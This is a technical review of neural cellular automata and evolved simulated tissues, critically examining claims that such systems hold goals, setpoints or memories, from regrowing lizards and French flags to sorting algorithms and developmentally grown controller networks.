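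Grow-only training requires only that F(seed) look like the target, where F is one run of the automaton during training. A pool helps by reusing the result of one run as the start of another, so F(F(seed)), F(F(F(seed))) and so on must look like the target too. If errors grew from one run to the next, the pool would fill with bad pictures and the loss would rise. The loss stays low only if the rule has an attractor, meaning that it turns many slightly different versions of the picture into nearly the same one. Damage training adds pictures with holes to the starting states, which widens the attractor's basin.

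However, the loss constrains only the visible picture. Kvalsund and Stovold erased large circles from lizards grown by automata that had been trained with damage. The picture always came back, but in some runs the cells' values settled into a different cycle from the one before the damage. In one automaton the two cycles were 0.6 apart on average, while a run that returned to the original cycle came within 0.0009 of it.

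Pool and damage training were enough for the flower and the heart, but some automata work without one or both. *Multi-Texture Synthesis through Signal Responsive Neural Cellular Automata* (2024) reports that pool training alone lets an automaton repair a single repeating texture. An automaton that had learned several textures filled damaged areas with patches of the wrong ones until its training included damage. *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (2025), which trains automata on visual puzzles without a pool, reports that varying how many cells update at each step improves long-term stability.

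### Weights, seeds and prepatterns

An automaton's target can be stored in several places, which differ in what an experimenter would have to change to get a different target.

| Place | Which cells receive it, and when | How to get a different target |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every cell, at every step | Train the rule again |
| Seed | One cell, at the start | Start from a different seed |
| Prepattern | Each cell its own part, at every step | Lay out a different pattern |
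| Private memory | Each cell its own code, which may change during growth | Rewrite the codes |
| Condition signal | Every cell, at every step, from outside the grid | Send a different signal |

The flower and the heart grow from the same seed in the same program, so the difference between them must be in the trained weights, which Hartl and colleagues call "target-specific". This argument by elimination doesn't show that any group of weights corresponds to a petal. The program around the weights matters too. When Zuo and colleagues switched off the check for living cells after step 96, two of the five damage-trained hearts lost their shape.

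*StampCA* (Frans, 2021) moved part of the target from the weights into the seed. One network compresses a picture into a list of numbers, which becomes the seed cell's starting state, and a single shared rule then runs for 32 steps. The same rule could grow many of about 3,000 emojis, depending on the seed. Two seeds placed far enough apart grew two different emojis on one grid, which would be impossible if the weights alone determined the picture. The weights must still supply some of the picture, because the seed has only 64 numbers, while a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with four values each has 4,096.

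A seed can also produce forms that never appeared in training. Stovold trained a rule to grow a small heart when one channel of the seed was 0 and a large heart when it was 1. With the channel at 0.5, the rule grew a medium-sized heart. This is good evidence that the channel controls size, because an experimenter could have predicted the result. The same approach failed for colour. A seed with the codes for both green and blue grew a purple gecko.

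The seed exists only at the first step, so the automaton can repair itself later only if the seed's information survives somewhere else. Stovold tested this with sixteen geckos that differed only in which legs they had. Four channels of the seed each specified one leg. Stovold grew four-legged geckos and then cut off some of their legs. The wounds healed within 40 to 50 steps, but the healed gecko often had a different set of legs. Stovold concluded that the cells had kept no copy of the seed's code and that the gecko's current shape was the only record of which legs it should have, so cutting off a leg also erased the information that it should be there.

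An obvious remedy is to give every cell a copy of the code. Stovold found in 2023 that this sped up training but seemed to make the patterns less stable. *Identity Increases Stability in Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) reported better results, and one of its models learned to reproduce the seed's value in every living cell.

Biologists use the term "prepattern" for differences between cells that exist before any visible structure and guide where it forms. Béna, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata*, built an equivalent for automata that do arithmetic on grids of numbers. Each cell has ordinary channels and fixed ones, which the rule can use but not change. The fixed channels hold the prepattern. The shared rule contains several small networks side by side, and the prepattern determines how much each network contributes to a cell's next change. One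 rule could therefore move a matrix, rotate it or multiply it by another, depending on the prepattern. Training can find a prepattern for a new task without changing the rule. In the simplest version, each prepattern was tied to one layout, so one that moved a matrix from the bottom left to the top right could not move it back.

### EngramNCA and private memory

*EngramNCA* (Guichard, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) gave each cell a memory that its neighbours cannot read directly. Each cell has sixteen channels, of which eight are private in most of the experiments. The private channels hold a code that the paper compares to genes.

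Two networks take turns updating the grid. GeneCA changes only the public channels. In one experiment it learned to grow a blue square, a green circle and a red triangle, each from a seed with its own private code. All the other cells had zeros in their private channels, so this first stage amounts to storage in the seed, except that the code stays fixed as the pattern grows. Guichard and colleagues then froze GeneCA and trained GenePropCA, which changes only the private channels. GenePropCA can make GeneCA grow a leg in one spot and a head in another by giving the cells there different codes.

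For the lizard, GeneCA first learned the body parts separately. The two networks together then grew a torso from a seed with the torso code and added the legs, tail and head. When Guichard and colleagues switched GenePropCA off after growth, the lizard kept its shape. The private codes could no longer change, so they had become a prepattern laid out by the system itself.

This doesn't prove that the codes store the lizard's shape. The public channels were still present and might have been enough for GeneCA to maintain the shape, much as Stovold's geckos relied on their current form. A more direct test would exchange the codes of a leg and the tail in a finished lizard while leaving the public channels unchanged. If a tail then grew in place of the leg, and grew back there after damage, that would show that the private memory stores at least that part of the target.

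Private memory helped with movement. Guichard and colleagues trained EngramNCA on 500 frames of a gliding pattern from Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. EngramNCA kept the glider stable past the last frame, while an ordinary automaton with the same number of weights followed the video for a while before its pattern disintegrated.

The system also has weaknesses. The lizard grew successfully only from the exact seed used in training, and its quality dropped when the same pair of networks also had to grow a butterfly. Private channels also limit the system, because cells can't use them to communicate. Making four channels private had no visible effect on training, but with more than four, training became difficult and both the picture and its repair got worse. Guichard and colleagues trained each version only once and describe the results as noisy, so the direction of the effect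 is more reliable than its size.

### A condition signal for growing digits

*Conditional Morphogenesis* (Sakour, 2025) keeps the choice of target outside the grid. Its automaton grows handwritten digits on a 28-by-28 grid, always from the same seed. At every step, each cell receives ten extra numbers that specify the digit, with a 1 for the chosen digit and a 0 for each of the others. The rule is otherwise much like the one that grows the lizard and has 10,048 parameters.

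The signal only selects one of ten digits, so it contains little more than three bits of information. The weights contain whatever is needed to build that digit. The signal's advantage over a code in the seed is that damage to the grid can't affect it. When half of a 7 disappears, every remaining cell still receives the signal for a 7.

To check the results, Sakour trained a standard image classifier on real handwriting, and it recognised 96.3% of 1,000 grown digits. Most of its errors came from misclassifying about 30% of the 1s as 8s, which would account for roughly 3 percentage points of the 3.7% error rate. Sakour suggests that the 1s sometimes grew sideways and formed what looked like loops.

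Sakour trained without a pool or damage, yet the digits recovered almost perfectly within 48 steps after losing a random half of their active pixels. This is an easier test than repairing a large hole. A deleted pixel with four neighbours in the digit keeps at least one of them 15 times out of 16, so most gaps are next to cells that still have their hidden values. The evidence for lasting stability is weaker. Sakour ran the automaton to step 128, twice the length of a training run, and the mean squared difference between the pictures at steps 64 and 128 was 0.03. That is more than the 0.02 error Zuo and colleagues allowed in a passing picture, although the images aren't directly comparable. The grow-only flowers and hearts also looked fine at step 96.

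Some signals need only be brief. Stovold trained a green gecko to turn blue after one cell received a signal for one step, and to turn green again after the next signal. Once the signal has gone, only the gecko's own state can record which colour it should be. In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) erased the middle of a blue gecko without sending any signal, and the gecko healed but came back green.

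### Keeping one bit under noise

The gecko's colour is one bit of memory, and a single wound changed it. Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, looked for local rules that can protect one bit much better. Each side of their grid connects to the opposite side, and every cell is either +1 or −1. The bit is whichever value most cells have. At each step, every cell takes a new value that depends on its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, but with probability p it takes a random value instead. This noise may be biased towards one value.

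A rule counts as a robust memory if it preserves the majority value under a range of noise levels and biases, for a time that increases without limit as the grid gets larger. Isolated errors are easy to fix, but large patches of the wrong value are difficult because biased noise makes their borders advance at a steady speed. The rule has to remove a patch in a time proportional to its width. Simple models of magnets are too slow, since they take four times as long to remove a patch twice as wide.

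Suppose every cell takes the majority value among itself and its four nearest neighbours. In a square patch of errors, a corner cell is wrong and has two wrong neighbours, so three of the five values are wrong and the cell stays wrong. The other cells in the patch have even more wrong neighbours, so the patch stays forever, whatever its size, even without noise.

The mathematician Andrei Toom found a rule that works by leaving out two of the neighbours:

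new value = majority of (the cell, the cell above it, the cell to its right)

Now the top right corner of the patch is outvoted, because the cells above it and to its right are both correct. The corner changes to the correct value. The cells directly to its left and directly below it are then outvoted in the same way, and they change at the next step. The correction moves diagonally across the patch, and a cell i places to the left of the corner and j places below it changes at step i + j + 1. A square of n by n errors is therefore gone after 2n − 1 steps, which is 19 steps for a 10 by 10 square. Correct cells outside the square never change, because none of them has errors both above it and to its right. An irregular patch disappears at least as fast as a square that contains it, since removing errors from the starting state never produces more errors later.

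Pajouheshgar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. When all cells update at once, a majority vote within the 3 × 3 neighbourhood is a robust memory if and only if a half-turn changes the arrangement of voting cells. This is because a straight border between +1 and −1 looks the same after a half-turn if the two values are also swapped. If the vote has the same symmetry, the border can't move in either direction, and some patches never shrink. With unbiased noise and cells updating at random times, one asymmetric five-cell vote tolerated random values in about 26% of updates, compared with about 14% for Toom's rule.

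Pajouheshgar and colleagues then used training to look for memories that don't work by majority vote. Each run began with a grid of one value that contained large patches of errors. They added noise, applied the rule for one to eight steps and penalised every departure from the correct value. The results went back into a pool, as in pool training. The cells had no hidden channels. After training, they fed all 512 possible neighbourhoods into the network and recorded whether each output was positive or negative. The finished rule is therefore a list of 512 bits, which replaces the neural network.

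Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced a robust memory. Most of the others produced something like a symmetric vote, which fixes small errors but leaves some large patches in place. None of the 37 was a majority vote. One shrinks patches into small moving triangles, and another squeezes them along a slanted line. In simulations, these two tolerate random values in more than a fifth of updates when the noise is unbiased, but only in about 3% to 10% when it always favours the same value. All 37 still work in simulations when cells update at random times.

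One of the rules works only with noise. Without noise, small islands of −1 in a grid of +1 last forever. A moderate amount of noise that favours +1 breaks up the islands, and the grid then keeps its stored bit.

The ability to correct errors doesn't depend on any particular entry in the list. Pajouheshgar and colleagues had to flip about 50 or more of the 512 bits at random in each of three rules they studied most closely before the rule was more likely than not to lose its ability to remove patches. Below the noise threshold, the chance of losing the stored bit falls exponentially with the width of the grid.

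These grids maintain a global value without a central record of it. Each cell stores only its visible value, so it has no room for a second copy of the bit. The rule doesn't contain the bit either, because the same rule preserves +1 in one grid and −1 in another. A wrong cell changes because of the values next to it. If an unusually large burst of noise turned most of the grid to the other value, Toom's rule would remove what was left of the original and preserve the new value just as well.

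This exposes a gap in the test of changing only the setpoint. An experimenter who flips every cell changes the value that the grid restores without changing the rule, and can predict the outcome, so the bit counts as a stored setpoint under this test. But the stored value is also the value being corrected, so the grid has nothing to compare its present state with, unlike a thermostat, whose dial is separate from the room's temperature. The test can detect a comparison only if the experimenter changes something other than the pattern that the system restores.

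The results from one-bit grids also limit what anyone can conclude from training a lizard. Zuo and colleagues showed that pool training is enough to hold two simple pictures for 4,096 steps, and that damage training is enough to repair a certain kind of hole. But the loss depends only on the resulting picture, so a rule that computes its distance from a stored lizard gets the same score as one that responds to local borders, as Toom's rule does, if both produce the same picture. Unlike the cells in the one-bit grids, the lizard's cells have twelve hidden channels that could carry an error signal, and finding one would require measuring or altering those channels directly.

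## Simulations of behaviour that was never selected for

An evolutionary algorithm runs many candidate rules for a fixed number of steps, scores the results and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best. As in grow-only training, nothing that happens after the last step affects the score. If a tissue still holds or repairs its pattern long afterwards, selection didn't directly reward that behaviour, and one possible explanation is that the tissue has acquired a goal. In two studies, Levin's laboratory ran evolved tissues far beyond the last step used in selection. A simulated French flag mostly survived in one, and a simulated face gradually lost its eyes in the other.

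### A flag whose cells receive their own error

The biologist Lewis Wolpert posed the French flag problem to clarify how cells in a tissue can form three different bands in the right order. Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, evolved a solution on a grid of cells that all use the same network. Each cell is red if it contains up to 5 units of a simulated morphogen, white from 5 to 10 and blue above 10. The network controls colour only indirectly, by setting how much morphogen the cell sends to its neighbours, how far its gap junctions open, and how much it sends of two other signals, "stress" and a substance that reduces stress. All cells start blue. An evolutionary algorithm related to HyperNEAT searched for the network over 250 generations of 350 candidates, scoring each by the percentage of cells with the right colour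 in runs of 100 steps.

The cells also have to stay alive. Each starts with 70 units of energy and uses 0.8 per step, plus 0.25 whenever it changes colour, so a cell that gained no energy would die within about 88 steps. The energy a cell gains depends on how closely its whole stripe matches the flag. A correct red cell therefore gains less in a half-finished stripe than in a finished one, and its survival depends on cells it has no direct contact with.

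Most of the results come from one evolved tissue, which Pio-Lopez and colleagues chose because stress signals influenced its growth. Over 20 runs, it matched 94.4 ± 0.84% of the flag on average. In the run they describe in detail, it scored 95.1% at step 90 with four cells wrong, which implies a grid of 81 cells. At step 110, they turned the last two columns of the red stripe white. The tissue corrected the stripe within 10 steps, although a few blue cells appeared among the white ones, and its score returned to 95.1% by step 200. When they turned the entire red stripe white, the tissue died. It had built a red stripe during development, but from a uniform blue start, and it did less well from random starts. Its basin of attraction therefore excludes many arrangements of colours.

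After 1,000 steps, ten times as many as selection had covered, the detailed run scored 96.3%, one more correct cell than before. The average over 20 runs was lower, at 87.7 ± 13%. The spread was about fifteen times wider than before, so some runs must have kept the flag almost intact while others lost a good part of it.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues argue that evolution scaled up the cells' metabolic goal of staying alive into an anatomical goal that belongs to the tissue. The list of inputs to each cell's network counts against this. One of the eleven inputs is the size of the cell's group, which consists of all cells of the same colour connected to it through open gap junctions. Another is the error between that size and the size of a finished stripe:

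error = | 100 − 100 × (cells in the group) / (cells in the tissue ÷ 3) |

If all 81 cells form one blue group, the group is three times the size of a stripe and the error is 200. In a finished stripe, the error is zero. No cell could calculate the error from its immediate neighbours. The program counts the cells in the group, compares the count with a target size that the programmers chose, and gives each cell the result.

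The error doesn't specify which colour belongs where, since three stripes of the right size in the wrong order would also have an error of zero. Cells can get that information from their energy. Each network receives its cell's present and previous energy, so it can respond to changes in how much energy the cell gains, which depends on the match with the flag. The tissue's target therefore affects the running cells through both the error and the energy, in addition to determining which networks reproduce. Evolution found a way to reduce these errors that no one had specified, by moving morphogen around, but it didn't have to create the larger goal, which was already in the program. Evolving the tissue again without the size and error inputs would better test whether goals scale up from cells.

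Unlike the lizard, this tissue has a setpoint in the strict sense, although the surrounding program makes the comparison. Pio-Lopez and colleagues came close to changing only the setpoint. They switched the target pattern of ten evolved tissues at step 60 without changing the networks, while white cells replaced any cells that died. The tissues reached 74 ± 17.4% of the new pattern on average. This suggests that the cells follow the reward during their lifetime, but the figure is hard to interpret without the score of a tissue that did not respond to the change.

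### Late remodelling in the flag and in flatworms

In the detailed run, the finished flag stayed stable for almost 200 steps and then began to change without outside disturbance. Stress rose at steps 285, 322, 395 and 896. Each time, the tissue had drifted from the flag, partly because it was still rearranging misplaced blue cells, and it then corrected itself. Pio-Lopez and colleagues predicted from this that animal tissue might also start remodelling long after it seemed finished.

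They tested the prediction on planarians. They cut fragments from just in front of the tail and kept them for three days in a drug that blocks ERK, a signalling pathway involved in regeneration. The fragments regenerated without heads. They followed 181 headless worms until death. About 40 of them (22%) changed shape at least four weeks after the cut, some as late as 18 weeks. Of those that changed, 61% regained a normal body with one head, 18% split and grew a head at the rear wound, and the rest developed outgrowths that never became heads. The other 78% of the 181 worms only shrank, since a headless worm can't eat.

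The worms' late recovery is weak support for the simulation. *Formation and Spontaneous Long-Term Repatterning of Headless Planarian Flatworms*, a 2021 preprint, described it two years before the simulation appeared. The changes also run in different directions, since the simulated tissue leaves a nearly correct pattern and then returns to it, whereas the worms keep an abnormal shape for weeks and correct it only in a minority of cases. Any system that stays in a temporarily stable state until a chance fluctuation dislodges it would show a sudden late change. The match therefore doesn't favour this model over others, and it gives no reason to think that planarian cells receive anything like a size error.

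### A face that loses its eyes

In *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025) evolved a neural cellular automaton to form a smiling face on a 16 by 16 grid in 35 steps. Each cell has four channels. The largest of the first three determines whether the cell belongs to the background, the face or an organ (an eye or the mouth), and the fourth is hidden. Evolution chose the weights of the shared network and the 1,024 starting values (four for each of the 256 cells). The face therefore doesn't grow from a single seed, and the starting values may already contain some information about its layout.

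The algorithm selected for this score:

score = (2 × correct cells at step 35 − 256) + a × (steps with a perfect face) − b × (pairs of steps with no change)

The first term gives 256 points for a perfect final face. The second rewards tissues that finish early and hold the pattern, and the third is meant to keep development from stalling. *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence* (Hartl, Risi and Levin, 2024) used the same formula for an 8 by 8 Czech flag, typically with a = 0.25 and b = 0.5.

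The evolved face was complete after about 20 steps and lasted until step 35. When Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin ran the simulation for 1,500 steps, the face's score gradually fell. In the runs they highlight, some tissues lost one eye around steps 600 to 700 and both by about step 900, another eventually lost its mouth, and one kept an approximate face for an exceptionally long time. The round outline survived much better than the organs. Part of the fall in score may not reflect decay, because an imperfect tissue loses points even for staying the same, but the missing eyes are visible in the pictures of the grid.

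At every step, the program adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.125 to each channel, although the abstract states that this ageing occurs "even without noise or programmed degeneration". Uncorrected, this noise would produce a typical drift of 0.125 × √64 = 1 after 64 steps and 3, the largest value a channel can take, after 576 steps. The noise also explains why the runs differ. They all use the same network and starting values, so without noise every tissue would lose the same organ at the same step or none at all.

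The experiments support a narrower claim, that the face decays even when noise and damage don't increase. Adding damage sped up the decay in most cases. When the noise rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps, the score collapsed around step 400. Gradually closing the connections between cells caused a collapse around step 500, when half were closed. Random mutations to the network were surprisingly harmless, and most tissues kept a good face for all 1,000 steps. None of these experiments shows what would happen with no noise at any point.

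Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin interpret the decay as a loss of goal-directedness. On their account, a commitment to a shared anatomical goal holds the cells together during development, and once they reach that goal, the collective "begins to disband". They also give a plainer explanation, that evolution selected the tissue for development and never for its later behaviour. Only the first explanation implies that completing a goal causes decay.

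The plainer explanation fits the evidence better. The network's weights are frozen, so in the ordinary runs the rule is the same at step 1,000 as at step 35, and only the state of the grid has changed. The cells also keep correcting errors after development. In another experiment, they acted less and less often, and their occasional corrections held back the noise until around step 800, when the face collapsed. By then, each cell was acting in only about 1% of steps. A tissue without a goal doesn't have to decay either. In Hartl, Risi and Levin's model, a pattern with inactive cells and no noise stays as it is. Zuo and colleagues' pool-trained automata also finished growing, but they kept their patterns because training had covered later states.

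Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin also restored lost organs. Whenever fewer than 60% of an organ's cells were correct, they reset cells in it to their starting values. When they reset the whole organ, it soon dissolved again. Resetting only the wrong cells worked much better, and about 5 to 15 such interventions kept a tissue stable for 1,000 steps, with a score of around 200. When they also monitored and corrected the cells bordering the eyes, an average of 5 or 6 interventions was enough, and some tissues needed only 1 or 2.

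They conclude that the tissue retains a dormant memory of its lost organs. They also cite active information storage, a measure of how well a cell's past predicts its next state, which stayed high where the eyes had been. But cells that slowly switch between two types would also score high, whether or not their states described an eye. The interventions also supply a lot of information. The program finds the wrong cells by comparing the tissue with the target face, then restores values that evolution selected for those exact positions. The recovery shows that the unchanged rule can still hold an eye once the cells are close enough to the right state, but not that the tissue remembered where the eye belonged.

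Astonishing Labs, which sponsors the laboratory's research, also works on ageing. Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin acknowledge that their simulation doesn't prove a similar mechanism causes ageing in animals. They propose comparing this tissue with one that has also learned to maintain itself.

### Why the flag lasted and the face decayed

| | French flag | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Steps covered by selection | 100 | 35 |
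| Longest run | 1,000 steps, 10 times as long | 1,500 steps, 43 times as long |
| Feedback about the target during a run | Energy and stripe-size error | None |
| Incentive to change or stand still | Each colour change costs energy | Standing still can cost points |
| Source of randomness | Order in which cells act | Noise in every channel at every step |
| Starting state | All cells blue | Evolved separately for each cell |

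The results differ partly because the tissues ran for different lengths of time. Ten times the selected period would be 350 steps for the face, when the highlighted tissues still had both eyes. The flag had also deteriorated on average after 1,000 steps. If it ran for 4,300 steps, it might lose a stripe, just as the face lost its eyes.

Feedback is probably the most important of the other differences. When the flag drifts, the program reports a larger size error and gives the cells less energy, and their network evolved to respond to both signals. The cells of the face receive nothing that depends on the target. If noise pushes an eye into another state that the rule also keeps stable, the cells get no signal that it is wrong. An experimenter could test this by holding the flag's energy and error inputs constant after step 100. If the flag then decayed like the face, its stability would depend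 on the program's comparisons rather than on anything the cells had stored.

The flag task also favours networks that settle down, because changing colour uses a cell's energy, whereas the face task penalises a tissue in which nothing changes. That penalty may not apply to a perfect face, since a 64-cell Czech flag could earn 64 + 25 × 0.25 = 70.25 points by holding its pattern for all 25 steps. But it could still favour networks that keep changing until the pattern is perfect, and these may be less stable after noise damages the pattern. The reward for holding the face covers at most about 15 steps, from the face's completion to the end of selection, which is too few for slow drift to matter.

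In animals, too, building a pattern and maintaining it can depend on different things. *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance* reports that the signals that determine where a planarian regenerates an organ don't fully determine where it maintains one. After the body axis changes, organs that are now in the wrong place compete with correctly placed ones for migrating precursor cells.

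### Stress as a shared error signal

Levin has proposed that stress measures a cell's distance from its setpoint, and that cells coordinate by leaking it to their neighbours. In the flag study, cells could evolve to use or ignore such a signal. In the main tissue, forcing stress to zero cut the average score to 67.3 ± 2.8%, and the cells of the red stripe died at step 99. But of ten successful tissues, this was the only one that died without stress, and three scored higher without it. The average for all ten fell only from 93% to 91.5%.

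The exceptional tissue also did better when the target changed at step 60, scoring 89.2%, while the other nine averaged 73%. Pio-Lopez and colleagues report that the difference is significant (p = 0.03) and suggest that stress may help tissues adapt. The test compares a single tissue with the average of nine others, and that tissue may differ from them in other ways. Removing stress from it while the target changed would have been a more direct test.

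Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, built the signal into the model. They scrambled a black and white picture of a smiling face on a 30 by 30 grid and let the cells rearrange themselves. A cell's stress is 1 if its colour is wrong for its position and 0 if it is right, so the program again compares the tissue with a preset target. Correct cells broadcast the location of any stressed neighbour, and a stressed cell of the opposite colour moves towards the strongest such signal by swapping places with neighbouring cells. It can't swap with correct cells, so they block its path. When cells share stress, a blocked cell passes its stress on to the correct cells around it, which then open a temporary tunnel.

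A genetic algorithm then selected the arrangements that gave the best picture after the cells had moved. With sharing, the population reached a perfect face after about 400 generations. Without sharing, fitness was 0.91 after 1,000 generations, while a control whose cells couldn't move reached 0.975. Limited movement was worse than none in the long run because it improved the finished picture early on, so selection put less pressure on the underlying arrangement, which hardly improved. On a 50 by 50 grid, no population reached a perfect face within 1,000 generations, and the one with sharing fell behind the immobile control before starting to catch up.

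These controls show that the tunnels help, but they don't isolate the effect of sharing stress. In Levin's hypothesis, leaked stress makes neighbouring cells move more readily, but in the simulation the correct cells stay where they are and let others pass through them. A population whose cells could always pass through each other, without any stress signal, might do just as well. Passing through other cells also explains the larger "cognitive light cone" that Shreesha and Levin report, because a cell that nothing blocks can travel further. They measured the greatest distance at which a moving cell displaced another, which was 30 cells with sharing and 5 without.

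They also compared maps of stress with the target picture and found no consistent resemblance. Similarity rose from about 0.53 to 0.61 for a thumbs-up picture but fell from about 0.47 to 0.25 for the face. They conclude that the system's goal is largely hidden from outside observers and compare this to the privacy of minds. But the goal was hidden only because of the variable they plotted. The maps left out the cells' colours and mixed each cell's stress with its neighbours'. An observer who can see each cell's colour and individual stress could read off the target at any moment, because there are only two colours. An unstressed cell already has its target colour, and a stressed cell needs the other one.

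### Goals in sorting algorithms

Levin makes a much broader claim about unplanned behaviour in his blog post *Short thoughts on AI alignment*. He argues that even simple systems have goals and motivations that are not in their algorithms in any conventional sense, and that what a language model writes may reveal little about whatever mind it has. One of his two main examples is a study of programs that sort numbers.

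*Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) treats each number in a list of 100 as a cell that moves itself. In its version of bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its number is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its number is larger. In insertion sort, a cell swaps only to the left, once the numbers on that side are in order. In selection sort, a cell can jump to a distant position. Some cells were "frozen" and couldn't start a move, but sorting still worked fairly well. When one cell was frozen but others could still move it, bubble sort sorted every list perfectly.

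Zhang and colleagues report that the lists sometimes became less sorted before they became more sorted, which they call delayed gratification. For bubble sort, their index of this behaviour rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. They argue that the lists backtrack more when there are obstacles and that this is a basic form of problem-solving.

Whether the list backtracks depends on how one measures progress. Zhang and colleagues count the numbers that are larger than the number to their left, with the first always counting as correct. In the list 3 4 1 2, three of the four are correct. Bubble sort may swap the 4 and the 1, giving 3 1 4 2, in which only two are correct, so by this measure the list has moved away from its goal. If one instead counts the pairs of numbers in the wrong order, the same swap reduces the count from four (3 and 1, 3 and 2, 4 and 1, 4 and 2) to three.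 Every swap in bubble sort or insertion sort exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order, so it reduces this count by exactly one, with or without frozen cells. These are the only two algorithms in which backtracking clearly increased with the number of frozen cells, yet by the second measure they never backtrack. Each comparison depends on the results of earlier swaps, and this local feedback is enough to sort the list, although Zhang and colleagues describe their cells as having no feedback.

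Their other unexpected finding was that when a list mixed cells following different algorithms, cells with the same algorithm tended to cluster during sorting, although no cell could detect which algorithm another was using. At the start, about half of the neighbouring pairs matched. The share peaked at 0.72 for bubble and selection sort, 0.69 for selection and insertion sort, and 0.65 for bubble and insertion sort. In control lists, where the two labels stood for the same algorithm, chance alone produced peaks of 0.65, 0.57 and 0.61. Mixing different algorithms therefore raised the peak by 0.04 to 0.12.

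Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation without attraction between cells. Selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps to sort a list, while the other two algorithms need about 2,450 to 2,480, so its cells reach their places early and end up next to each other, and the slower cells arrive later. The explanation also predicts which clusters last. When the lists contained repeated numbers, so that cells with equal numbers could stay in any order, clustering persisted to the end only in the two mixtures that included selection sort.

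The paper nevertheless describes the cells as "preferring to associate with their 'kin'", and its discussion refers to properties that such systems "actively seek to maximize". It says there is "no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules, but argues that predicting such behaviour often requires different concepts. Dennett's standard would justify describing the clustering as a preference if that improved prediction, but the difference in speed already predicts which cells cluster and when.

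The clustering also does not meet the paper's own definition of a goal as a target state that a system can reach despite a range of challenges. Suppose an experimenter takes a finished list with repeated numbers and breaks up a cluster by swapping cells that have the same number but different algorithms. The list would still be sorted, and all three rules move a cell only when its number differs from the other cell's, so no cell would move and the cluster would never re-form.

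## Neural networks grown from compact developmental programs

The lizard automaton is trained by scoring the picture on the grid. When growth produces a neural network that steers a robot, the programmer usually has no particular network in mind and scores only how well the robot moves. Either the structure that growth reaches or the task that the finished network performs could then count as the system's goal, and a system can restore one while losing the other.

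### Connections computed from coordinates

The simplest encodings skip growth. HyperNEAT, which Ken Stanley and colleagues introduced in 2009, evolves a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. The method places all the neurons of a larger network in advance, then computes the connection weight between each pair of neurons by running the CPPN on their positions.

Suppose 100 input neurons form a 10 by 10 sheet, and each connects to all 100 output neurons on a second sheet. A direct list of the weights would have 10,000 entries. A CPPN with two hidden units can produce all of them:

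w = g(3x₁ − 3x₂) + g(3y₁ − 3y₂) − 1, where g(z) = exp(−z²)

Here (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are the positions of the two neurons, with coordinates from −1 to 1. The function g equals 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on both sides. Two neurons at the same position on their sheets get a weight of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If they are one unit apart in x only, the weight is about 0, and if they are one unit apart in both directions, it is about −1. Each input neuron therefore excites the output neurons opposite it and inhibits distant ones. The genome has seven numbers: four that multiply the coordinates, two that multiply the g terms (both 1), and the constant −1. On sheets of 20 by 20 neurons, the same seven numbers produce 160,000 weights.

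The seven numbers don't include the layout of the neurons or the choice of g, both of which the programmer supplied. *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such choices matter. Its CPPN also assigns each neuron a function for turning its inputs into an output, and evolution can add functions to the available set. The task was four-bit parity, deciding whether a four-bit input has an odd number of 1s. The initial set had no wave-like functions such as the sine. When evolution added functions at random, 70% of runs succeeded, and every successful run ended with a wave-like function in its set.

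Networks of steadily rising functions can compute parity if some of their weights are negative, although Claret and colleagues argue that they cannot. In their later runs, evolution solved parity without wave-like functions once neurons could also take the minimum or maximum of their inputs. But the results do show that what a short genome can achieve depends on building blocks that aren't counted in its length.

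### Growing the weights step by step

*HyperNCA* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural cellular automaton to grow the weights of a controller. The automaton starts from a three-dimensional grid of random numbers and runs for about 20 steps, after which one channel supplies the weights. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusts the automaton's update rule according to the controller's score. The cells receive no information about the task while they grow.

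Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, grew the network itself instead of a grid of weights. Their neural developmental program consists of three networks that control this growth, which can start from a single neuron. Each neuron's state is a short list of numbers. In each cycle, the neurons pass their states along their connections, and a small network shared by all neurons updates them. A second shared network determines which neurons divide, and each new neuron connects to its parent and the parent's neighbours. A third network sets the weight of every connection from the states of the two neurons it joins.

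| Method and task | Numbers in the growth rule | Weights grown | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperNCA, walking robot | 314 | 1,792 | 1,192 | 1,078 for a one-step encoding with 704 numbers |
| HyperNCA, walking robot with a deeper network | 548 | 22,960 | 1,075 | – |
| HyperNCA, lunar lander | 226 | 288 | 252 ± 63 | 264 ± 28 for a one-step encoding with 252 numbers |
| Developmental program, pole balancing | 162 | 33 | 500 | 500 is the maximum |
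| Developmental program, lunar lander | 868 | 78 | 116 ± 124 | 200 counts as solved |

The walking robot's score is the distance it covers. HyperNCA did better than the small one-step encoding on this task, but a larger one-step encoding with 5,280 numbers scored over 1,400. That encoding was trained with a different evolutionary algorithm. HyperNCA's count of 314 also leaves out the random starting grid, which has more than 2,000 numbers. The algorithm draws this grid once and every candidate rule starts from it, so evolution can exploit any patterns in it.

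The developmental programs in the table are larger than the networks they grow. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi acknowledge this and point out that the same program could in principle grow a much larger network. But larger networks sometimes did worse. In a version trained with backpropagation, the lunar lander's score peaked at 130 with 37 neurons and fell to 110 with 77.

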